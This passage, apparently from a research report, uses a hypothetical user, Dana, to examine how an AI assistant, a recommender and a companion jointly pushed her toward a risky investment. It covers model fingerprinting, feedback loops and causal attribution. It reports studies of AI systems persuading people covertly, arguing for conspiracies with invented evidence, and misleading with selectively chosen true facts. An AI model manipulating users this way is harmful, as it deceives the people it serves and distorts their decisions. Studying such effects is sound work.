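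In Dana's case, the investigator would first look for questions that the assistant answers unusually, then ask the companion each one several times. As controls, the investigator would put the same questions to apps known to run on the assistant's model and apps known to run on other models. A shared model is likely if the companion gives the assistant's unusual answer to 16 of 20 questions, while apps on the assistant's model match on 15 to 18 and apps on other models match on 3 to 6. The companion's 16 matches would be much weaker evidence if apps on other models usually matched on 14.

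Patterns of refusal may also help. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) starts from the observation that these patterns leave traces inside a model that persist when developers modify it but differ between independent model families. Measuring these traces directly requires access to the model's internals, which Dana's investigator won't have. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that methods using only a product's replies are less reliable because the replies vary more.

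The survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) lists things that can disturb a behavioural fingerprint, including random variation, different system prompts (the developer's standing instructions), safety filters and model updates. The companion has all of these, so a failed match doesn't show that the models differ. Because its instructions to be warm may change almost every sentence, unusual factual errors are probably more useful than style for finding a match.

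*Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) points out that evidence about a model's family doesn't establish its version, or which model a service used for a particular request. A match found in December could show that the companion now uses the assistant's model family without showing that it did so in May, when Dana was talking to it about the investment.

Swap tests are more useful because they check whether the shared component causes the lean. The investigator could work with the companion's developer to run it on a different model while keeping the instructions, memory and Dana's messages the same. If the companion's replies score +0.30 towards the investment with the original model and +0.10 with the replacement, the change of model accounts for 0.20 of the lean. If the score stays near +0.30, the lean could come from the instructions or Dana's messages. It could also come from training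 data the two models share, so the investigator should try more than one replacement.

An investigator can also use a swap to test for shared sources, by keeping both models and changing the articles they retrieve. For example, the investigator could remove the promoter's article. If both products then become less enthusiastic, the article was a common cause of their enthusiasm.

Without a developer's help, the investigator can send Dana's messages directly to the suspected foundation model, but must guess the companion's hidden instructions. Past updates may provide better evidence. If the model's supplier released a new version on 3 June and both products became more encouraging that week, while products on other models didn't, a shared model would be a good explanation. The investigator would still need to check whether good news about the investment came out at the same time.

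### When models agree because they are right

Capable models may give the same answers because those answers are correct, so agreement on correct facts about Dana's investment is poor evidence that two products share a model.

This is why Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, instead adjust for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Two independent systems that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions will agree on 82% of them, because both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%. If two systems with that accuracy agree on 91%, halfway between 82% and 100%, their score is 0.5. The full measure also treats different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for how likely the models were to give each answer. Goel and colleagues found that models'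 mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. Higher accuracy can therefore explain some of the agreement between strong models, but not why their remaining errors match.

Both approaches need correct answers to compare with, but these may not be available for a new investment. Gorbett and colleagues partly solve this by asking each system separately about two claims, exactly one of which must be true. For Dana, these could be "This investment charges a withdrawal fee" and "This investment charges no withdrawal fee". If both systems accept both claims, they share at least one error, and the investigator can tell this without knowing whether there is a fee.

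The check misses consistent errors. If both systems say there is no fee and reject the claim that there is one, they pass even if the fee exists. After Gorbett and colleagues corrected for models' tendency to say yes, the check caught between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models had accepted in their written answers. The models' confidence won't reliably reveal the rest. In a small test on 46 difficult science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that four models from two companies all failed six of them, and that wrong answers shared between the companies tended to be confident.

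Whether Dana should invest depends partly on how Dana feels about risk. Reasonable advisers could disagree even if they knew all the facts, so the systems can't all be agreeing just because they found the correct answer. The investigator could give ten human advisers the same facts and the same description of Dana. If the advisers split six to four while every AI product encourages Dana to invest, the products have left out a disagreement that Dana would have heard by asking several people.

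## Tracing how one system's influence becomes another's input

Dana's products could also lean the same way because each responds to how another has already influenced Dana. For example, the assistant explains the investment in the first month, and Dana gets curious and watches a video about it. The recommender then offers more videos, which raise new questions that Dana takes back to the assistant. This is a feedback loop, in which one system's influence returns as input to the same system or another. It doesn't require a shared model or data exchange between the companies, because Dana carries the influence from one product to the next.

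### How much a loop can add

Suppose the assistant's first explanation raises Dana's rating by 4 points, and a fraction g of every push returns as a new push. If g is 0.5, the first return adds 2 points, the second adds 1 and the third adds 0.5. If P is the first push, the total is:

P + gP + g²P + … = P ÷ (1 − g)

So 4 points become 4 ÷ 0.5, or 8. At g = 0.2 they would become only 5. When g is below 1, each return is smaller than the last, and the returns shrink toward zero. If g is exactly 1, every return adds another 4 points. If g is above 1, each return is larger than the last, but g would eventually have to fall because the scale ends at 100.

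One can think of g as three links multiplied together: how much a change in Dana affects Dana's behaviour, how strongly the product responds to that behaviour, and how strongly Dana responds to the product. Links of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7 give a g of about 0.5, and a single weak link is enough to keep the loop weak.

How much of the total builds up within the six months also depends on how long each return takes. If each takes a week, the total reaches 7.5 of its 8 points in three weeks. If each takes a year, no return reaches Dana in that period.

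*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) derives a similar threshold for a group of people who consult one language model that also learns from them. Neither side accounts for its own opinions coming back, so both count those opinions twice. Let λ₁ be the model's trust in each person and λ₂ each person's trust in the model, where 1 means trusting the other as much as oneself. With n people, the group converges on the truth if nλ₁λ₂ is below 1 and never does if it is above 1. For 100 people, trust of just over 0.1 on each side crosses the threshold. For one person and one model, at least one would have to trust the other more than itself. A runaway loop is therefore much harder to produce in Dana's own chats than in a large population, though Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group gets bigger.

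Influence can return, or pass from one system to another, by at least five routes.

| Route | What passes along it | Delay | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | Dana's changed viewing | Days | A randomised experiment on a real platform |
| Questions | The subject and slant of what Dana asks | Seconds | Laboratory experiments on parts of the loop |
| Memory | Stored notes and old chats | Minutes to a day | Working products, with no measured effect on beliefs |
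| Search | AI-written pages | However long a search engine takes to find the page | Audits of which pages AI search cites |
| Training data | Web text, chats and ratings | Months | Simulations and ambiguous usage data |

Only the click route has strong evidence of a push going through a real product and back to the same users.

### Clicks that change a recommender

That evidence comes from a campaign meant to reduce late-night viewing. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) compared 200,000 users of a large Chinese short-video platform, which had randomly assigned half of them to the campaign. For about a week in 2022, between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the ranking of short videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to sleep. The boost stopped once a user had received one of these videos, and a typical user receives about 400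 videos a day.

Night-time use rose by 14.75% during the campaign. For the next eight weeks, it stayed about 3.6% to 6.9% above the control group's. Total use rose by about 2% at first, but that difference disappeared after the sixth week.

Luo and colleagues think the recommender had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity content, and that those users' responses to the reminders corrected the estimate. The feeds did change after the boost ended. Gaming videos, for example, kept a share almost 4% larger than in the control group (about 4.1% of the feed, compared with 3.9%). Time spent on live streams, which the boosted ranking didn't control, stayed the same.

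The experiment had no group whose recommender stopped learning, so Luo and colleagues had to infer the learning from the feeds. Users also watched a larger share of what they received in almost every category, which could mean that the matching improved or that the users changed. A recommender can also reveal an existing taste without creating it, as the first video might have done if Dana had always been curious about investing.

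Simulations have produced differing results on how such loops affect one person's viewing or buying. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) used Amazon shopping data and found that the loop made each person's purchases more varied but the group's less varied. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) used retail and music data and found that each person's consumption became less varied over time.

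A company that owns both an assistant and a recommender can send data from the assistant straight to the recommender, without waiting for the user to click on anything. Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its AI to choose the posts and ads they see. Someone who chats about hiking might then see hiking groups or ads for boots. Meta excludes conversations about health, politics, religion and some other sensitive subjects from ad targeting, but its list doesn't include money. *Instagram begins use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025) reports that the revised privacy policy also allows Meta to use data from its other products to personalise its AI.

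### Questions that steer an assistant

If Dana's questions become more favourable to the investment each month, the assistant's replies may too, even if nobody changes the assistant. Dohnány et al. call this mutual reinforcement "bidirectional belief amplification" and argue that it could strengthen harmful beliefs in vulnerable users. Their framework is theoretical, but experiments have tested some of the links.

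Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, briefly showed 50 people sets of 12 faces and asked whether each set was more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time. Another 50 people then did the task with the network, answering each time before they saw its answer. This second group chose "more sad" about 50% of the time before working with the network and 61% of the time by the last block of trials.

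When people saw other people's answers instead, their bias didn't grow, but presenting human answers as an AI's was enough to raise it from 49.0% to 54.6%.

Glickman and Sharot never retrained the network on the last group's answers, so they tested the links but not the full loop. Their figures allow a rough estimate of g. The network turned a bias of 3 percentage points into one of 15, about five times as large. The people who worked with it became 6.4 points more biased on average, or about 0.4 of the network's bias. Multiplying 5 by 0.4 gives a g of about 2, so the bias would at first grow with each pass through the loop.

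But the factor of 5 depended on noisy training data. When Glickman and Sharot trained the network on accurate answers with a 3-point bias added, the network's bias stayed at 3 points. If people still took on 0.4 of that bias, g would be 0.4 and the bias would shrink with each pass through the loop. Applying the larger figure to commercial assistants is therefore risky.

Someone who picks up a bias from one AI can also carry it into other products after they stop using that AI. In three experiments reported in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors when they worked without it. Dana could similarly pick up an overly optimistic view from the companion and then ask the assistant a question that assumes it.

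### Memory that moves between assistants

If Dana changes assistants, a stored note such as "interested in high-risk investments" can move too. Sanglaji (2026) announced in *Make the switch* that Google's Gemini could import memories and full chat histories from competing products. Gemini can use an imported memory in the next chat, though downloading a full history from the old product may take up to a day. At launch, Google didn't offer the feature in Britain, Switzerland or the European Economic Area.

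Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* recommends prompting the old assistant for everything it has stored, in the user's own words where possible. Claude may then drop personal details unrelated to work, so Dana's interest in investing might be lost. *Memory Canonicalization* (2026) describes the memories of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as separate, with no shared format, so what one assistant has stored usually reaches another only when a user moves it.

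When a saved note moves from one assistant to another, it may arrive without its history, such as the fact that the old assistant saved it after a single question. In United Nations University's *The Invisible Handshake*, Tshilidzi Marwala argues that something similar happens when people paste one model's answer into another. The second model builds on the first one's framing, so its agreement looks like independent confirmation. Marwala suggests labelling text that comes from earlier AI output, but doesn't measure how often the problem occurs.

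An investigator could measure the note's effect with another swap test, asking the new assistant the same questions with and without the imported memory.

### AI-written pages in search results

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that in August 2026 about a quarter of the web pages a crawler could reach contained AI-generated or AI-edited text. AI search engines cite such pages. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four of these search engines. Of the cited pages whose text they could extract, about 16% appeared to be AI-generated. The rate was 7.3% for ChatGPT, 9.4% for Perplexity, 14.7% for Gemini and 27.8% for Copilot. These are probably underestimates, because the detector missed about 31% of articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI text.

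*What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) found that AI search engines cited pages more often when their titles and paragraphs matched users' questions, and that every page ChatGPT cited had come up in its own searches. A promoter could therefore have an AI write pages that answer questions like Dana's, and an AI search engine might cite them to Dana.

There is some evidence that AI-made material influences the people who see it. Glickman and Sharot showed people pictures of financial managers generated by Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed white men. Participants picked a white man as the most likely financial manager 32% of the time before seeing the pictures and 38% afterwards. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no significant change. But an AI-written page can be accurate, and a citation doesn't establish that Dana read or believed the page.

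This route is usually a chain rather than a loop through Dana, because Dana's new enthusiasm won't affect what is on the web unless Dana publishes something. In the formula, an AI-written page about the investment would add to P, the first push, and leave g unchanged.

### Training on earlier output

Models can also pass influence to later models through training data. *Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026) says developers respond with data cleaning, watermarking, synthetic-data policies or, sometimes, "blissful ignorance".

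Most research on this route concerns model collapse, in which models get worse as they train on more AI output. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls collapse inevitable if models train only on AI output, but says keeping enough real data in the mix can reduce it. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a more pessimistic theoretical result, in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. *Dream machine* (2026) calls the evidence "mixed" on whether the output of released models has narrowed. For Dana, the more relevant risk is that a model could remain excellent overall and still inherit an earlier model's optimism about one investment.

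Qiu and colleagues studied how people's beliefs might enter the same cycle. They used a small OpenAI model to simulate both 100 people and an "authority" that summarised those people's views. The simulated people consulted the authority repeatedly, and on all four contested subjects they ended up near one extreme.

They then measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in users' messages, using 837,989 real conversations from 167,062 users of a site that offered ChatGPT. On each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer model, the trend in variety turned downward. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures pointed towards less variety after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant. Over the whole period, variety fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users.

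Qiu and colleagues treat these results as early evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. The newer models may not have trained on these users' conversations. Dana's chats would be a tiny part of any training set, so an update during the six months would be closer to an outside influence than to Dana's own influence returning.

### Telling a loop from a shared model

A loop and a shared model can both make products favour the same thing, but the timing should differ. When a shared model changes, both products should change as they adopt it, whatever Dana does. In a loop, one product changes first, then Dana's behaviour, then the other product. For example, the assistant might start to favour the investment in week 3, Dana might first search for videos about it in week 4, and the home page might fill with them in week 5.

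Timing can mislead, though, because influence could seem to have passed from the assistant to the companion when the companion's developer had simply adopted a new model a month after the assistant's developer did. The investigator should therefore check whether companions also began to lean that month among people who don't use the assistant. If they did, the cause is probably the new model and not a loop.

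Interrupting one link is a better test. Dana could keep using the video site but turn off its viewing history, so that new viewing no longer affects the recommendations. This should weaken a loop that runs through the history, but a lean from another source should remain. Deleting the app would be a worse test, because it would also remove the recommender's own push. If a first push produced a rise of 8 points with the history on and 4 with it off, g would be 1 − 4/8, or 0.5.

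Luo and colleagues' experiment contained a similar check. People who never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. couldn't receive the boost, and their use didn't change. Some effects in the experiment were still present after eight weeks, so a few days without viewing history might not be enough. A new account would avoid the old history, though Dana's own memories would remain.

One person can't provide both results at the same time, and alternating between them would mix up their effects. A randomised trial would be more convincing. Qiu and colleagues suggest that outside researchers could use a browser extension to alter chatbot replies for some users. An extension that removed signs of Dana's enthusiasm from each question would stop influence from passing through her questions while she kept using the assistant.

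### Why most loops probably stay small

Many loops seem to weaken on their own. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, the effect on total use disappeared within two months. In Glickman and Sharot's face experiment, the first group answered "more sad" 56.7% of the time in the first block but 51.9% in later ones, without an AI's involvement. In Hosseinmardi and colleagues' YouTube experiment, following the recommendations led to less partisan viewing than the real user's own choices.

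A loop can also improve someone's judgement. When Glickman and Sharot asked people to estimate what percentage of dots on a screen were moving right, working with an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. If Dana's assistant responded to growing enthusiasm by giving more attention to the risks, g could be negative. At g = −0.5, a first push of 4 points would shrink to 4 ÷ 1.5, or about 2.7.

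Having varied sources may also help. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites preliminary evidence that opinions end up less polarised in networks that mix people and AI. Dana also gets information from friends, newspapers and a bank statement, which need not reflect the influence of the three products.

These are good reasons not to assume a runaway loop, but several weak loops can have a large effect together. Suppose one loop through the recommender has a g of 0.3 and another through the assistant has a g of 0.4. Alone, the first would turn 4 points into 5.7, and the second would turn 4 points into 6.7. If both run at once and their returns add up, g is 0.7 and the 4 points become 13.3. A company that tested only its own loop would miss most of this growth.

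### Credit for starting and amplifying

Suppose the assistant starts a 4-point push and a loop through the recommender increases it to 8. Removing the assistant would prevent all 8 points, and removing the recommender would prevent 4. Crediting each system with the points its removal would prevent gives 8 + 4 = 12, because the last 4 points needed both systems and are counted twice. Rules for dividing credit can handle this overlap, but the investigator first has to establish what else might have started the loop.

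The case for giving the originator most of the credit is weak if almost anything could have started the push. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, one boosted video was enough to change some people's feeds for weeks. If a friend's remark would have led Dana to watch the same first video a few days later, removing the assistant would only have delayed the rise, and the recommender would deserve more of the credit.

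The recommender's developer might answer that it only responded to Dana, and would have done the same for gardening. That is a reason to doubt that the recommender favoured the investment, but it still made the rise larger. The developer has a better argument if Dana would have kept returning to the subject anyway. Suppose an ordinary search box would have given a g of 0.2. The first 4 points would then have become 5, so the adaptive recommender added only 3 of the 8 points.

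It therefore makes sense to report the size of each first push separately from the g of each loop. The two also have different remedies. Halving the assistant's push would reduce the total from 8 points to 4, but might mean making an accurate explanation less useful. Lowering the recommender's g from 0.5 to 0.2 would reduce the total to 5, and would also limit the effect of pushes that start with a friend, an advert or another AI product.

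## Estimating what each system, and all of them together, caused

The size of a push and the strength of a loop both depend on what would have happened otherwise. To estimate them, an investigator compares the rating Dana gave with the ratings Dana would have given if one or more products had been missing. Statisticians call these ratings potential outcomes. Dana has one for each situation that could have occurred, but only one situation did, so the investigator has to estimate the other ratings.

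Dana could have used or not used each of the three products, which makes eight combinations. The table below gives Dana's potential outcome for each, using invented numbers. Points are relative to 26, the rating Dana would have reached with none of the products.

| Products in use | Points caused | Dana's rating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 26 |
| Assistant | 4 | 30 |
| Recommender | 6 | 32 |
| Companion | 2 | 28 |
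| Assistant and recommender | 16 | 42 |
| Assistant and companion | 8 | 34 |
| Recommender and companion | 10 | 36 |
| All three | 24 | 50 |

The solo effects add up to 12 points (4 + 6 + 2), half of the joint effect. The other 12 points are the interaction effect. Six of them come from combining the assistant and the recommender, which together cause 16 points, while their solo effects add up to 10. Perhaps the assistant's explanations make the videos easier to follow, and the videos give Dana more to ask about. Each of the other two pairs adds 2 points in the same way, and the last 2 points appear only when Dana uses all three products.

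The table also gives the leave-one-out effects. Without the assistant, Dana would have risen by 10 points instead of 24, so the assistant's leave-one-out effect is 14. The recommender's is 16 and the companion's is 8. These add up to 38, more than the 24 points the products caused together. The companion's developer could truthfully report an effect of 2 points after testing it on people who use nothing else, while a rival could truthfully report 8 after removing the companion from people who use all three.

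### Randomising every combination

The most reliable way to fill in such a table is to recruit many people like Dana before their ratings change and randomly assign each to one of the eight combinations for six months. Curious people and people with rich friends would then be spread about evenly across the groups, so differences between the groups' average ratings would come from the products or from chance.

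The number of people needed depends on the size of the effect:

people per group ≈ 15.7 × (SD ÷ effect)²

The sample sizes here give an experiment an 80% chance of detecting a difference between groups at the usual 5% threshold. If changes in the rating have an SD of 12 points, as they did among the non-users, detecting the 24-point joint effect takes only about 4 people per group. Detecting the recommender's 6-point effect takes about 63, and the companion's 2-point effect about 565. Interactions take more people because each estimate combines the errors of more groups. Detecting the 6 extra points from combining the assistant and recommender would take about 126 people per group. Detecting the last 2 points, which appear only with all three products, would take about 2,260 per group, or about 18,000 across all eight groups. With a small budget, it makes sense to compare all three products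 with none first, and estimate the separate effects and interactions later.

People assigned to use an AI product may not see the content whose effect is being measured. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 American voters a purpose-built chatbot. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. This moved the group's attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations on average, but 40% of the group never had a conversation that mentioned the subject.

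Being in the group raised the share of people who received the chatbot's argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations on the people who received the argument because of their assignment. This calculation assumes assignment affected attitudes only through those arguments. In the same experiment, a single openly persuasive conversation moved people's attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations.

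On Dana's scale, which has a standard deviation of 15, the effect of the eight weeks of covert persuasion would be about half a point and that of the open conversation about 5.4 points. The invented solo effects of 2 to 6 points are therefore high for products that aren't trying to persuade anyone. However, basic income came up in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations, usually in passing, while Dana had forty chats with the assistant about the investment.

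### A well-measured effect of one system

Much larger effects are possible when a system argues directly for a claim. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model randomly assigned to argue for or against it.

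When arguing for the conspiracy, a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed raised belief by 13.6 points, and the standard version raised it by 11.9. The standard version lowered belief by 12.9 points when it argued against the conspiracy. In the fourth experiment, the researchers gave newer models permission to invent evidence. Belief rose by 23.2 points with Claude Opus 4.6, 20.9 with Grok 4 and 16.1 with Gemini 3 Pro. It fell by 14.0 with GPT-5.2, which mostly ignored the instruction and argued against the conspiracy.

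The third experiment is closer to Dana's case, because GPT-4o had instructions to use only accurate arguments. The rise shrank to 4.55 points. A model can mislead with true statements by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context.

After the conversations promoting a conspiracy, the researchers told participants that the AI had misled them, and another copy of the model rebutted its false claims. Belief in the conspiracy then fell by 19.2 points in the first experiment and 15.4 in the second, leaving participants 5.8 and 3.2 points below where they had started. The correction came immediately, so it doesn't show that a belief would be as easy to reverse after six months. The correction also relied on rebutting false claims, and Dana's assistant made none.

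The experiments had no group that skipped the conversation, so the rise of 11.9 points is a before-and-after change that could include some drift. The difference between the two randomly assigned groups, 11.9 + 12.9 = 24.8 points, doesn't have this weakness. However, it measures the effect of arguing for a conspiracy instead of against it, not the effect of using a product compared with not using it.

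### Experiments with several AI advisers

Researchers have to vary more than one system to measure an interaction. The closest experiments vary the number of AI advisers or how much they agree.

Song, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, had 93 people discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five AI agents. All participants got the same scripted arguments, either from one agent or from several taking turns. When the agents disagreed with them, people with three agents moved 0.51 points towards the agents' view on a six-point scale, while people with one moved 0.16 points away. Five agents didn't move people further than three did. The number of agents made no detectable difference on one of the two topics, and each group had only about 30 people.

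In Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), *More Isn't Always Better*, participants made 50 predictions, such as whether a person described to them earned more than $50,000 a year. They answered, saw advice from one, three or five AI models that were each right 70% of the time, and answered again. On the income questions, people with three advisers were right 73.7% of the time, and people with one were right 70.6% of the time. People with three advisers also did better than people with one at predicting whether speed daters wanted to meet again, but not whether defendants would reoffend. People with five advisers did no better than people with three.

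This experiment also shows how the same people responded to different levels of agreement among their advisers. On the income questions, when people with three advisers initially disagreed with the majority, they switched to its answer 84% of the time if the panel was unanimous and 44% if it was split. When their first answer was right and the majority's was wrong, they kept their answer 21% of the time against a unanimous panel and 60% against a split one. But Tsuchiya and Baba didn't assign agreement at random, so the questions on which the advisers agreed may have differed in other ways.

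Lee and Lee (2026), in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, controlled which agents agreed with each participant. The 127 participants each had four rounds of discussion with three GPT-4o agents. In one group all three agents disagreed with the participant throughout, and in another only one did. In a third group one agent disagreed at first, and the other two joined it in the third and fourth rounds. On factual questions, people's opinions changed fastest and most when all three agents disagreed throughout, and least when only one did. On questions of value, the differences between groups were smaller and less consistent.

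*DeliberationBench* (2026) tested six models on twelve topics, with and without a discussion, but each participant talked to only one model. The results can show which model is more persuasive, but not the combined effect of two models on one person.

No published experiment appears to have assigned people to every combination of a separate assistant, recommender and companion. The experiments with several advisers make an interaction plausible, since the same arguments were more persuasive when advisers agreed. They also suggest that the interaction could be negative, because the fourth and fifth advisers added little. If Dana's products had mostly repeated one another, their joint effect could have been 8 points instead of 24.

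### Taking a system away

As more people use AI, it gets harder to find study participants who have never used it. Researchers can instead take a system away from people who already use it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The one-day group was the control, partly so that both groups would feel they were in the same kind of study.

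Loneliness fell by about 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group, which also saw more people in person. Two weeks after everyone could use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16. The 14-day group reported still using AI less at that point, so the lasting difference might come from this lower use as well as from the original break.

Zhao and colleagues followed earlier experiments that paid people to stop using Facebook or Instagram. Some of those experiments found more offline socialising and better well-being. Payment affects who takes part. *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (2025) asked people whether they would give up Instagram for a month for various sums, and carried out one of the choices for a random 1% of them. Someone who accepts $10 is probably less attached to Instagram than someone who refuses $100, and may respond differently to losing it. Zhao and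 colleagues recruited only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week.

People who lose access to an AI assistant may also replace it with something else. To stop participants from switching assistants, Zhao and colleagues used a browser extension that blocked 36 AI services. It could detect ChatGPT messages from any device, but the researchers had to rely on self-reports for other assistants used on a phone. Among people who finished the study, 81% of the 14-day group and 92% of the control group complied fully. Some participants asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would otherwise have put to an AI. This may partly explain why they felt less lonely.

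People's habits can also stay much the same after a forced shutdown. *Reddit Rehab* (Waltenberger, Voggenreiter et al., 2025) studied people who had used independent apps to read Reddit before Reddit shut them down in July 2023. Only 22% of these people left Reddit permanently, and the shutdown had no discernible effect on activity across the platform. An investigator who assumed that all the apps' users had lost access to Reddit would have been badly wrong.

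Suppose an investigator withdraws Dana's assistant at the start of the six months, and Dana turns to an AI search engine that has half the assistant's effect. Dana's rating would then rise 17 points above the baseline, instead of the 10 it would rise without a replacement. The withdrawal would appear to prevent 7 points, although the assistant's leave-one-out effect is 14. Both figures are useful, since 14 points is what the assistant contributed and 7 is what Dana would gain in practice from giving it up.

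The result also depends on when the investigator withdraws the assistant. If that happens only after Dana's rating has reached 50, Dana will still remember the assistant's explanations, so the rating might not fall even if the assistant was essential to the rise.

### Switching a product on and off for one person

Doctors sometimes test a drug on a single patient by alternating it with a placebo in random order. If the symptoms ease whenever the patient takes the drug and return whenever they take the placebo, the drug probably works for that patient. This design is attractive for Dana because it doesn't rely on averages over other people. But it requires the effect to wear off between periods, and changes in belief often last.

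Suppose two weeks with the assistant raise Dana's rating from 26 to 30, and the rating then stays at 30 for two weeks without the assistant. The difference between the two periods is zero, although the assistant caused a 4-point increase.

A side experiment by Velez and colleagues suggests how long an effect might last. They had people discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to present it favourably, which moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations. Three weeks later the effect was 0.101, about 60% as large. An effect that kept fading at that rate would take about 14 weeks to fall to a tenth of its original size. Testing all eight combinations on Dana for two weeks each, with 14-week gaps, would take more than two years, and by then the investment and the products would have changed.

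Dana's own actions could make the effect last longer. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people tend to persist with something they have put money or effort into, even when stopping would be better. If Dana buys a small stake while the assistant is on, owning it may keep the rating high after the assistant is off. Deliberately correcting the belief wouldn't solve the problem either. In the conspiracy experiments, the corrections left people's belief weaker than it was at the start, so Dana would begin the next period with a different belief.

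On-off trials are better suited to habits that respond quickly. The investigator could turn personalised recommendations off on randomly chosen days and count how often Dana checks the investment's price. If, over several weeks, Dana averages five checks on days with recommendations and three on days without, the recommendations probably cause about two extra checks a day. This would be evidence about one of Dana's habits, but it wouldn't show how the rating reached 50.

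### Estimating effects from records alone

By the time anyone investigates, Dana's six months are over, and only the records remain. Advertisers have a similar problem. A customer may see a search advert, a video and a banner before buying a phone. The industry calls working out what each contributed multi-touch attribution. Simple rules give all the credit to the last advert or divide it equally, even if the customer would have bought the phone anyway.

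*Causally Driven Incremental Multi Touch Attribution Using a Recurrent Neural Network* (Du, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) describes a system built for the Chinese retailer JD.com. The system first learns to predict purchases from the adverts each person saw on each day, along with competitors' adverts, prices and the person's characteristics. A recurrent neural network suits this task because it processes events in order and carries information forward from earlier ones. The system then removes a brand's adverts from a customer's record and predicts again. If the chance of a purchase is 5% with the adverts and 2% without them, the system credits the adverts with 3 percentage points and divides that credit among them using Shapley values.

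With records from thousands of people, an investigator could train a similar model to predict changes in the willingness rating. Running it on Dana's record with the recommender's exposures removed would give an estimate for the row with only the assistant and companion. Repeating this for every combination would fill the whole table without an experiment. However, no one holds the combined records and ratings of many people like Dana, whereas JD.com already had data on adverts and purchases for about 300 million users.

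Confounding is a more basic problem, because whatever leads people to see something may also lead them to change. For example, investment videos might raise everyone's rating by 6 points, but people who are already curious might watch more of them and would become keener anyway.

| | Watched the videos | Did not watch |
|---|---|---|
| Curious | 80 people, up 20 points | 20 people, up 14 points |
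| Not curious | 20 people, up 8 points | 80 people, up 2 points |

Ratings rose by an average of 17.6 points among viewers and 4.4 among the others. A model without data on curiosity would therefore estimate the videos' effect at 13.2 points, more than twice the true figure.

If the records do show who was curious, reweighting can correct this. Half of the people watched the videos, but 80% of the curious ones did, so each curious viewer gets a weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 0.625. Each viewer who wasn't curious gets 0.5 ÷ 0.2, or 2.5. After the same correction for people who didn't watch, the averages are 14 and 8, and the difference is the correct 6 points.

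*CausalMTA* (Yao, Gong and colleagues, 2022) uses weights of this kind for fixed characteristics such as age and education. For behaviour that changes over time, it trains a network to summarise a person's history in a way that doesn't help predict which type of advert they will see next. This is meant to break the link between the person's interests and the adverts they see. The method assumes that fixed characteristics and changing behaviour have independent influences, which may not be true of Dana, since a cautious person might respond to a run of investment videos quite differently from a bold one.

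Neither method can adjust for a cause that leaves no trace in the records, such as a friend's remark over dinner. An analyst can also adjust for too much. If the assistant's explanation in the first month made Dana curious, treating that curiosity as part of Dana's character would remove some of the assistant's effect from the estimate.

Du and colleagues acknowledge that their data lack random variation in who saw what, and say that randomising every type of advert would be infeasible at JD.com's scale. Yao and colleagues report that CausalMTA predicted purchases better than earlier methods, but a model can predict well and still be wrong about causes. A harder test is to compare estimates from records with randomised trials, as Brett Gordon and colleagues did in 2019 with 15 advertising experiments at Facebook. The standard methods they tested often failed to reproduce the experimental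 results, even with extensive data on the users. An estimate for Dana based only on records should therefore have a wide margin of error, and it would help to check the same model against at least one randomised withdrawal.

### From an average to one person

Even a perfect experiment would give only averages. If the three products raised ratings by an average of 24 points, they might have raised everyone's by 24, or raised half the people's by 48 and left the rest unchanged.

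Information about a person narrows the estimate of how much a system changed them. Costello and colleagues looked for traits that predicted who changed most. They estimated that whether the AI argued for or against a conspiracy made a difference of 39.1 points for the quarter of people who were easiest to persuade, and 17.5 points for the quarter who were hardest. People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade, and frequent AI users were harder. These are still averages for smaller groups, and two people with the same traits can respond differently.

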